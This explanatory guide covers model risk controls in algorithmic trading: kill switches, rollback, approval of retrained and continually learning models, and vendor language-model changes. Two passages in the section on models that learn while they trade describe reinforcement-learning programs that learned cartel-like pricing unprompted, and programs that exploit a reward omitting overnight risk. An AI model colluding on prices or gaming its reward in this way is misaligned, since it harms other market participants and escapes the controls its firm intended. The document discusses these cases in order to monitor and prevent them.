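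Staff who can stop a model manually need a rule they can apply before they understand the fault. For example, the rule might let any member of the monitoring team disconnect a model if its position passes the limit and nobody can explain why within one minute. At Knight, senior staff saw the positions at the open, but the router traded for about 45 minutes.

### When a market maker stops quoting

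Stopping a model suddenly can also harm the market. The FCA describes algorithmic trading firms as a major source of liquidity, the supply of orders that others can trade against. If a market maker offers 4,000 of the 10,000 shares available at the best price and then withdraws, the next buyer of 10,000 shares has to pay more for the last 4,000.

Knight was the designated market maker for some stocks, which means it had a formal duty to quote prices in them. Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Sağlam (2018) report in *Slow-Moving Capital and Execution Costs* that these stocks became harder to trade in the two days before another firm took over, including those Knight had traded little during the failure. This suggests that losing a functioning market maker harms trading separately from the damage done by faulty orders. But Knight was also short of capital, so the finding does not isolate the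 effect of pressing a kill switch.

RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions, so the right speed depends on the fault. If a model is sending orders in error, the firm should stop it at once, because every further order adds to the disorder. If its forecasts have only become less accurate, the firm can quote wider spreads in smaller sizes and withdraw over several minutes. Triggers based on market volatility need particular care, since many firms may use similar ones and withdraw at the same moment.

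### What rollback cannot undo

When a trading firm rolls back an update, it can restore the old model's files, but its positions, open orders and hedges are now different, and prices have moved, perhaps because of its own trades. The old model may also be out of date. For instance, a version from before India's new closing auction would be built for continuous trading until 3:30 p.m.

Exchanges sometimes cancel trades made in error. In August 2013, an upgrade at Goldman Sachs led to option trades at prices far from the market. Two exchanges later cancelled about 80% of the erroneous contracts on their platforms, but the bank still lost tens of millions of dollars, according to unnamed sources in Better Markets' *Goldman losses from options glitch in tens of millions* (2013). A firm can't rely on cancellation after a poor model update, because an exchange has little reason to cancel bad trades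 made at ordinary prices.

The firm should first compare its positions with the old model's current targets. It can keep whatever overlaps with those targets, which also reduces the switching costs described under gradual rollout. It then has to decide whether to sell, hold or hedge the rest.

Suppose the firm holds $9 million of an unwanted share that trades $100 million a day and has a daily volatility of 2%. Under the square-root impact law with Y = 1, selling the whole position would move the price by 60 basis points and cost an average of 40 basis points, or $36,000. But the fault has unsettled the market, so selling today costs twice as much. The firm expects normal costs tomorrow, but by then the share will typically have moved 2% up or down, changing the position's value by $180,000. The last column adds a charge of 20 cents for each dollar of this risk, a rate each firm has to choose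 for itself.

| Choice | Trading cost | Typical gain or loss while waiting | Cost with risk charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell everything today | $72,000 | Close to zero | $72,000 |
| Hold and sell tomorrow | $36,000 | $180,000 | $72,000 |
| Hedge today and sell tomorrow | $38,000 | $127,000 | $63,000 |
| Sell half today and half tomorrow | $49,000 | $90,000 | $67,000 |

The hedge is a sale of index futures, which costs 1 basis point to open and 1 to close. It removes only half the variance of the share's price, because the other half comes from news about the company. In the last row, the second sale costs more than it would alone, because some of the first sale's impact remains in the price.

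Selling at once and holding cost the same here, and both options in between cost less. A firm with little spare capital would set a higher risk charge, which favours selling today. If the market were trading normally, selling today would cost $36,000 and waiting would save nothing.

Holding looks worse if the firm's own faulty orders pushed the price up. Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Sağlam (2021), in *Slow-moving capital and execution costs*, found that stocks Knight bought heavily rose by about 4% during the failure, those it sold heavily fell by about 4%, and prices took a day to return. A 4% fall on the $9 million position would cost $360,000, far more than the firm could save by waiting. Selling quickly would not avoid all of this loss, because the firm's own sales would also push the price down.

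A market hedge would not have helped Knight much either. Its purchases and short sales nearly balanced, leaving a net position of about $350 million, so market-wide moves were a small part of its problem. Its loss was about 7% of its combined long and short positions. Some hedges also became more expensive. *Option Spreads and the Uncertain Cost of Equity Liquidity* (Linn and Kapadia, 2019) found that bid-ask spreads on options on the affected stocks widened by as much as a third.

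### What to run in the meantime

While the firm investigates, it needs a fallback.

| Fallback | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Previous model | The fault is in the update itself | It may be out of date and usually relies on the same data feeds |
| Simple rule | Client orders must continue, or positions must shrink | It ignores most information and may be easy for others to predict |
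| Human trader | A few large or unusual orders remain | It is slow and hard to scale |
| No trading | Nobody knows the cause | Positions stay exposed and client orders stay unfinished |

Rolling back to the previous model is the best choice only if the update caused the failure. If a data feed has started sending wrong prices, both versions will make bad forecasts. The firm can check for this by running the old model on the inputs that came just before the failure, without letting it send orders. If the orders it would have sent are also unreasonable, rolling back will not help.

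A model's age matters less in an emergency. In the earlier retraining example, a model's daily profit fell by $100 for each day since its training, so a version trained 60 trading days ago would earn $6,000 a day less than a fresh one. This shortfall is small compared with the losses from a serious fault, but it adds up if repairs take months.

For an investment firm, a day without trading may do little harm, since it keeps most of its positions overnight. An execution firm has clients waiting, so it could use a rule that splits each order into equal pieces over the day. Human traders could handle the most difficult orders but not all of them. If each of 500 daily orders needs five minutes of attention, the firm would need seven traders working a six-and-a-half-hour day without a break. A market maker could use a simple rule to quote wide spreads for small amounts, as long as the fault isn't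 in its price data.

A fallback also needs regular use, because code left unused for years can become dangerous as the rest of the system changes, as Power Peg did. The firm can send a small share of ordinary orders through the simple rule and keep the previous model running in shadow to find incompatibilities before an emergency.

### Restoring a complete version

A model's weights are useless without the exact calculations that prepare its inputs. Suppose one input is a share's annual volatility, and each version rescales it using the average and standard deviation from its own training data:

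scaled input = (volatility − average) ÷ standard deviation

The old version scaled volatility using an average of 15% and a standard deviation of 5%, while the new one uses 20% and 10%. If volatility today is 25%, the old model should receive 2.0. If the firm restores the old weights but leaves the new scaling in place, the model receives 0.5. With a weight of 4 basis points, this input adds 2 basis points to the forecast instead of 8. The software reports no error, and the forecast looks ordinary.

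The firm should therefore store each version as a single package containing the weights, feature calculations, scaling values, settings, code and the versions of any outside software it needs. The settings include decision thresholds, position sizes and the meaning of every flag. A hash, a short string computed from the package's files, changes if any part of the package changes. Before letting a server send orders, the firm can compare the hash of the package installed there with the approved hash. At Knight, comparing hashes across the eight servers would have revealed the missing installation.

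The firm should load current positions and open orders from the exchange or broker, not from the package. If it restores last week's record, the model will trade on holdings that no longer exist. Recent averages should be rebuilt from current market data, and a feature that uses the past 20 days of prices needs all 20 days before the model can trade. For a model that keeps learning, the firm also needs to save regular copies of the weights, so that it can restore one from before the trouble began.

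Finding a sound version to restore can be difficult if nobody knows when the problem began. In *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), the SEC accused a former developer at the investment firm Two Sigma of manipulating models the firm used to make decisions for clients. The case concerns alleged fraud rather than a failed rollback, but if someone secretly changes a model over many months, the previous version may contain the changes too. The firm then has to restore the last independently checked version.

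### Testing and restarting

Before restarting, the firm can run the restored version on stored inputs from a day when it was live. With the same starting state, its forecasts should match the recorded ones apart from rounding differences. A match shows that the package is complete, but not that the restored version suits today's market, so the firm should also run a short shadow test.

Tests should be kept separate from live trading. In October 2011, Knight used test data in a weekend disaster recovery exercise. One of its trading desks was still using that data to generate quotes on Monday morning, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. According to the SEC, Knight fixed the specific problem but did not consider more broadly whether its systems could stop erroneous orders. A restart check should therefore confirm that prices are current and come from the live feed.

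The first orders after a restart can be unusually large. If the old model's targets differ from the firm's positions by $40 million, the model may send orders for the whole difference within minutes. The firm can instead start with targets equal to its current positions and move them towards the old model's targets in steps, using the tight pre-trade limits of an early rollout. A version with a long live record can usually go through these steps faster than a new design, but only after its fills and positions match the broker's records.

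## Approval and records when a model is retrained often or keeps learning

A firm can roll back to an approved version only if it knows which versions it approved. That is easy for a model that changes twice a year. But a model retrained every trading day has about 250 versions a year, and one that adjusts its weights after every trade may have thousands a day. Nobody can review all of these by hand, so the firm has to decide which changes make a model count as new.

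### What European rules require

RTS 6 covers any algorithm whose output leads to orders, although it does not mention machine learning. Before a firm deploys or substantially updates one, a person designated by senior management must authorise the release. The firm must test, in an environment separate from live trading, that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways and keeps working in stressed markets. It must also check that the new version works correctly with the exchange's systems.

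Article 5 of the European Commission's regulation also requires firms to record when each material change to trading software was made, who made it, who approved it and what it was. An entry that reads "weekly retraining" would do little to explain why the model started buying bank shares in March, so the firm should also record the training data, the settings, the test results and the hash of the installed package.

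RTS 6 sets no numerical threshold for a material change. In its February 2026 briefing, ESMA counts a change as material if it could affect an algorithm's behaviour, risk or compliance with the rules. Taken literally, this includes almost every retraining. But ESMA presents retesting after retraining only as good practice to consider, which leaves the firm some judgement. The briefing is not binding, and national regulators can depart from it without explaining why. A firm that ignores it still needs its own defensible definition of a material change, because RTS 6 is binding.

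These duties can apply even to a model that only makes forecasts. ESMA counts machine-learning signals as part of algorithmic trading if they influence automated decisions about orders. It excludes programs that only suggest opportunities to a human trader, provided that no algorithm executes the trade.

RTS 6 also requires a yearly self-assessment, and ESMA wants national regulators to check how firms address AI in it. If a firm retrains a model every night, most of the year's 250 versions are out of use by the time the firm does the assessment, so it is more useful to examine the retraining procedure and a sample of its records.

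Most of the ten British trading firms in the FCA's 2025 review had a written definition of a material change. Some required a senior manager to approve every change, however small, and some checked for material changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor. Others had no written definition, or did not tell their boards about new releases.

Finding misclassified changes takes a fairly large sample. If 5% of the changes classed as minor were really material, fully retesting 20 of them would have a 64% chance of finding at least one material change. Retesting 60 would raise the chance to 95%.

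### Small changes that add up

ESMA warns that small recalibrations can accumulate into a material change that nobody has tested. Limiting the size of each update does not prevent this.

Suppose a firm stores 1,000 past market situations as a test set, and the approved model's average order across them is $100,000. The firm retrains the model every week. It installs the new version without further review if the average order is within 2% of the previous version's. Each week, retraining happens to raise the average order by 1.9%, so after n weeks:

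average order = $100,000 × 1.019ⁿ

| Week | Average order | Change from previous version | Change from approved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $101,900 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 5 | $109,900 | 1.9% | 9.9% |
| 6 | $112,000 | 1.9% | 12.0% |
| 26 | $163,100 | 1.9% | 63.1% |
| 52 | $266,100 | 1.9% | 166.1% |

Every update stays within the 2% limit, but after a year the model trades almost 2.7 times as much on the same information. Under the square-root impact law, its impact cost per dollar traded is 63% higher, and its total impact cost is more than four times as high.

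The firm can catch this with a second limit, measured against the last version that a person tested and approved. A 10% limit would trigger a review in week 6.

The problem can't be detected from the weekly figures alone. If each retraining instead raised or lowered the average order by 1.9% at random, the weekly changes would be just as large. But the average order would typically end the year within about 14% of its starting point, and would take an average of 36 weeks to breach the 10% limit.

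The approved version should change only when a person signs off a new one after the full set of tests. If software replaced it automatically every week, the second limit would be the same as the first. A breach should lead to a review rather than automatic rejection, because the market may have changed in a way the model should follow. For example, if trading volume in the firm's shares had also grown 2.7 times, the larger orders would cost no more per dollar than before.

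The firm should compare turnover, the largest positions and the response to a stored market crash as well as the average order, which could stay the same while a model moves from 500 companies' shares into 50. It should measure orders as well as forecasts, because in the earlier ten-share example six of the ten decisions flipped although no forecast moved by more than half a basis point. The test set also needs recent market situations, since one built before India introduced its closing auction would contain no examples of it.

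### Rules in the United States

American securities rules deal more with orders than with the models behind them. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, applies to brokers that send orders to an exchange for themselves or for clients. These brokers must have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. They must keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, review them regularly and have their chief executives certify them every year. The SEC used this rule in its case against Knight Capital.

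The rule does not require anyone to approve a retrained model. A hedge fund that trades through a broker must stay within the broker's limits, but the rule puts no duty on the fund itself. The model in the previous example could keep growing all year if the broker's limits were loose enough.

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve issued its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) jointly with two other bank regulators, replacing guidance from 2011. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance describes validation before first use as the normal practice, and ties the frequency of later checks partly to how often and how much the model changes. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validation is complete, the guidance suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

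SR 26-2 is not enforceable. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. It excludes generative and agentic AI, so it covers a bank's neural network for forecasting prices but not a language-model agent that places trades.

Regulators have since begun to fill this gap. In an April bulletin, the OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, said the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for assessing such systems, including those that banks use in market activities. The framework bases the strength of controls on the consequences of a failure rather than on technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may therefore need stricter control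 than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

The OCC's framework suggests that a bank assess each use of AI before deployment and again after a material change, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the American government's new official term for AI. Like SR 26-2, the framework creates no enforceable standards.

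Most of this guidance does not apply to hedge funds or independent trading firms, because they are not banks. But the SEC can still penalise an investment adviser that breaches its general duties to clients.

### Two Sigma's unprotected settings

Two Sigma, a quantitative investment firm, tested and approved its models but did not properly control who could alter them afterwards. According to the SEC's January 2025 order against the firm, model developers had full write access to a database that held settings for live models. Employees had recognised the weakness by March 2019, but the firm did not address it until August 2023.

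In its September 2025 fraud complaint, the SEC accused the developer Jian Wu of secretly altering at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. Wu presented the models as producing new forecasts, but the changes allegedly made them copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. The alleged changes began more than two and a half years after colleagues had spotted the weakness.

When one model copies another's forecasts, it can harm a portfolio even if those forecasts are good. If a firm gives ten models a weight of 10% each and one starts to copy another, the same forecast gets a weight of 20%, and the portfolio becomes more concentrated than intended. Each model's forecasts may still look reasonable when staff examine them separately.

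Some Two Sigma funds gained from the changes, but certain clients lost at least $165 million, which the firm repaid. Two Sigma's two advisory companies also paid $90 million in penalties without admitting or denying the findings. The penalties covered a breach of whistleblower protection rules as well as the model failures.

The indictment alleges that Wu received about $23 million in inflated pay and, after the firm uncovered the scheme, made further changes to hide the earlier ones, according to Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025). The complaint and indictment contain allegations, not findings.

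Written approval alone would not have prevented changes like these. A firm also needs to block developers from writing to the live settings and allow only its release software to install packages, and only if their hash matches an approved one. As a second safeguard, the firm can run the approved version on the same inputs each day and compare its forecasts with the live ones. If they no longer match, either the package or its inputs have changed.

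### Britain and Asia

In Britain, RTS 6 is still the specific rule for trading algorithms, but the FCA is paying more attention to AI in general. Salem (2026), in *The FCA has finally woken up to the AI revolution*, describes a review the FCA commissioned as a move away from its hands-off approach to AI agents that make financial decisions. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expect tougher supervision after the regulator found failings in the use of AI at more than 200 financial firms.

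India has a stricter rule for algorithmic trading by retail investors. Under SEBI's February 2025 circular, a provider whose algorithm hides its logic from users must register it again whenever that logic changes. If new weights count as new logic, a provider that retrains every week would have to register about 50 times a year. Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission took a broader approach in November 2024, telling licensed firms to validate and keep monitoring the language models they use, with extra safeguards for investment advice and research.

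### Models that learn while they trade

A model that learns from each new result has no separate releases to approve. The firm can instead approve the learning rule and limit how far the model may move from an approved version.

One method is a bounded update, which stops each weight from moving more than a distance b from its approved value:

lowest allowed weight = approved weight − b

highest allowed weight = approved weight + b

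Suppose the approved weight on one input is 4 basis points and b is 0.5. A faulty data feed would push the weight to −3 within an hour, but the bound stops it at 3.5. Once the feed recovers, the model can learn from correct data and move the weight back toward 4.

Many small changes can still add up in a large model. If a model has 1,000 inputs with a typical size of 1, and each weight moves by 0.01 basis points, the forecast will usually shift by about 0.3 basis points if the changes are random. It could shift by 10 basis points if all the changes move it in the same direction. The firm should therefore also cap the difference between the live forecast and the approved version's forecast.

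The firm needs a frozen copy of the approved version running in shadow, both to compare with the learning model and to take over if the learning model fails. If their forecasts differ widely and the frozen copy is more accurate, the firm should consider going back to it. If the learning model is more accurate, the frozen copy is probably out of date, and the firm should test the learning model's current version as a possible replacement.

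A firm can also separate learning from release. A copy of the model learns all day while the live version's weights stay fixed, and the copy replaces the live version in the evening if it passes automatic tests. The firm then has one release a day to record instead of thousands. However, the live model may be up to a day behind the market, which matters little for an investment model but could be expensive for a market maker. Dutta's crypto models were a compromise, since they made only small adjustments between releases and each full retraining had to pass a shadow test.

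Besides the price feedback described earlier, learning from live trading biases the training data because a model that learns from its own profits gets no results from trades it didn't make. Suppose one kind of trade earns an average of 2 basis points, with a standard deviation of 50, and the model stops making it if the first 25 trades lose money on average. The standard error of that average is 10 basis points, so the model has a 42% chance of abandoning a profitable kind of trade. It then gets no further results that could correct the mistake. If early luck leads it to keep making a bad kind of trade, later losses will correct it.

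The firm can reduce this bias by making a small random sample of the trades that the model rejects. If it makes 2% of them, each result should count 50 times in retraining, to represent the rejected trades it did not make. These trades cost money, and the large weights make the estimates noisy. A model that learns only from market prices mostly avoids the problem, because price moves are recorded whether or not the firm trades.

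Reinforcement learning needs further checks because the model can learn behaviour that nobody programmed. Aldridge and Krawciw cite a 2025 study by Dou and colleagues in which trading programs learned to keep profits above the competitive level, as a cartel would, without agreeing to or being told to. A review of the code before launch would not find this, so the firm has to monitor what the programs do.

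Aldridge and Krawciw also argue that firms should review the reward, the quantity that the program learns to increase, as strictly as any other risk policy. If the reward includes profit but not overnight risk, the program may learn to hold large positions when the market closes. Firms should therefore treat a program with a changed reward as a new model, even if the rest of the code stays the same.

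### When a vendor changes the model

If a firm rents a language model, its trading system can change even though its own staff have changed nothing. Aldridge and Krawciw describe an imaginary hedge fund that feeds news into a vendor's model and uses the results to predict share returns. If the vendor upgrades its model, the fund's returns can change without setting off an alarm, because the data feed, the language model and the portfolio software are all working properly.

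In that example, the vendor's model turns each article into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The seventh number might be high for bad news about profits in the old version and reflect something unrelated in the new one. If both lists have the same length, the fund's software will accept the new one without an error. Even if the new embeddings are better, the fund has to run its whole news history through the new version and retrain its own model before switching.

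An agent that makes trading decisions itself can also change how it answers between versions. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from other whole numbers fell from 84% to 51%. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. A trading system that expects a bare order such as "buy 500" could fail similarly if a new version adds an explanation.

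Those models are long out of date and the tasks did not involve trading, so the figures don't show how much current models change between versions. They are still good evidence that a firm can't assume a model's behaviour is stable just because the product's name has stayed the same.

The simplest protection is to pin the version, which means asking the vendor for a specific dated release instead of the newest one. But vendors retire old releases, so the contract should give the firm notice and enough time to run both versions side by side. The vendor may also change its safety filters or the software around a pinned model. A firm that downloads a model's weights and runs its own copy has more control, but it must pay for the hardware and may have to accept a weaker model.

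Repeat tests can reveal changes that the vendor doesn't announce. The firm stores a set of news items and account positions, runs the agent on them every day and counts how many decisions differ from those of the approved version. Many language models include some randomness, so a few decisions will differ even if nothing has changed.

Suppose 3% of decisions normally differ between two runs. With 1,000 stored cases, the firm should expect about 30 differences, with a standard deviation of 5.4, so it could raise an alarm if it sees more than 46. If a vendor update raises the rate to 6%, the test has about a 96% chance of detecting it on the first day. With only 100 cases and an equally strict threshold, the chance falls to about 15%.

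The test should compare decisions rather than profits, because a newer model may have learned from its training data what happened after the stored news, as in the backtests described earlier.

ESMA says that an investment firm using someone else's algorithm is still fully responsible for complying with RTS 6, and that its contract must give it enough information to show that it complies. The FCA's review found that some firms lacked a good technical understanding of how vendors had developed the algorithms they used. SR 26-2 says that vendors may withhold code and data, and recommends that banks monitor results. In September 2026, American bank regulators proposed new guidance on outside suppliers (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

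Many firms may not have such procedures yet. In a LinkedIn poll by Aldridge and Krawciw, 88% of the finance professionals who responded had no working system for governing agentic AI. Respondents chose whether to take part, so the true figure could be quite different. In a separate check of regulatory filings, only 24 of 75 large American money managers that disclosed using AI reported a formal governance policy, although others may have one they did not mention.

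### Does frequent approval make trading safer?

Having a second person review every update may catch serious faults that the developer and the automatic tests missed. Such faults are rare but expensive. However, each review delays an update that the model may need, and people who approve hundreds of routine changes will probably stop looking closely. A firm that retrains 50 models weekly would have about 2,500 approvals a year, or ten every trading day.

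The balance depends on the kind of update. In the example below, each review takes three trading days. As in the earlier retraining example, the existing model's daily profit falls by $100 for every day since its last training. A sound new design would earn an extra $2,000 a day.

| | Weekly retraining | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Releases a year | 50 | 4 |
| Chance of a serious fault | 1% | 10% |
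| Loss from an undetected fault | $500,000 | $2 million |
| Faults that automatic tests miss | 20% | 50% |
| Missed faults that the reviewer finds | 50% | 50% |
| Yearly losses that review prevents | $25,000 | $200,000 |
| Yearly cost of the delay | $75,600 | $24,000 |

In this case, the firm should review new designs by hand but approve routine retrainings through automatic tests. Reviewing retrainings by hand would be worthwhile if more than about 3% of the new versions had serious faults. It would also be worthwhile if one fault could cost $50 million, because the reviews would then prevent $2.5 million of losses a year. A firm can therefore justify lighter approval only if its pre-trade limits reliably cap the damage from a fault.

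The regulators' documents contain no real figures for such a table. The FCA found that some firms required senior approval for every change while others had much looser procedures, but it did not report which group lost less money through faulty updates.

Delay does the most harm after a sudden change in the market. A firm that needed four weeks to approve a model retrained for India's closing auction would have used a model built for the old closing price in about 20 auctions. SR 26-2 would let a bank use the new model early with tight limits. Article 5 of RTS 6 has no such exception for a substantial update, but it sets no minimum length for the review. A firm can decide in advance who may approve an urgent update, and trade less or not at all until that person approves it.

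For routine retraining, the firm can approve a procedure in advance. The approval would fix the features, training window, model design, tests and largest permitted difference from the approved version. A new version that meets these terms goes live automatically, and a person decides whether to release any other. Article 5 leaves open whether one authorisation can cover a series of later retrainings, so a European firm should agree with its compliance staff that it can, and still record every release. It also makes sense for the authorisation to expire after a few months, so that somebody has to rerun the full tests even if no limit has been breached.
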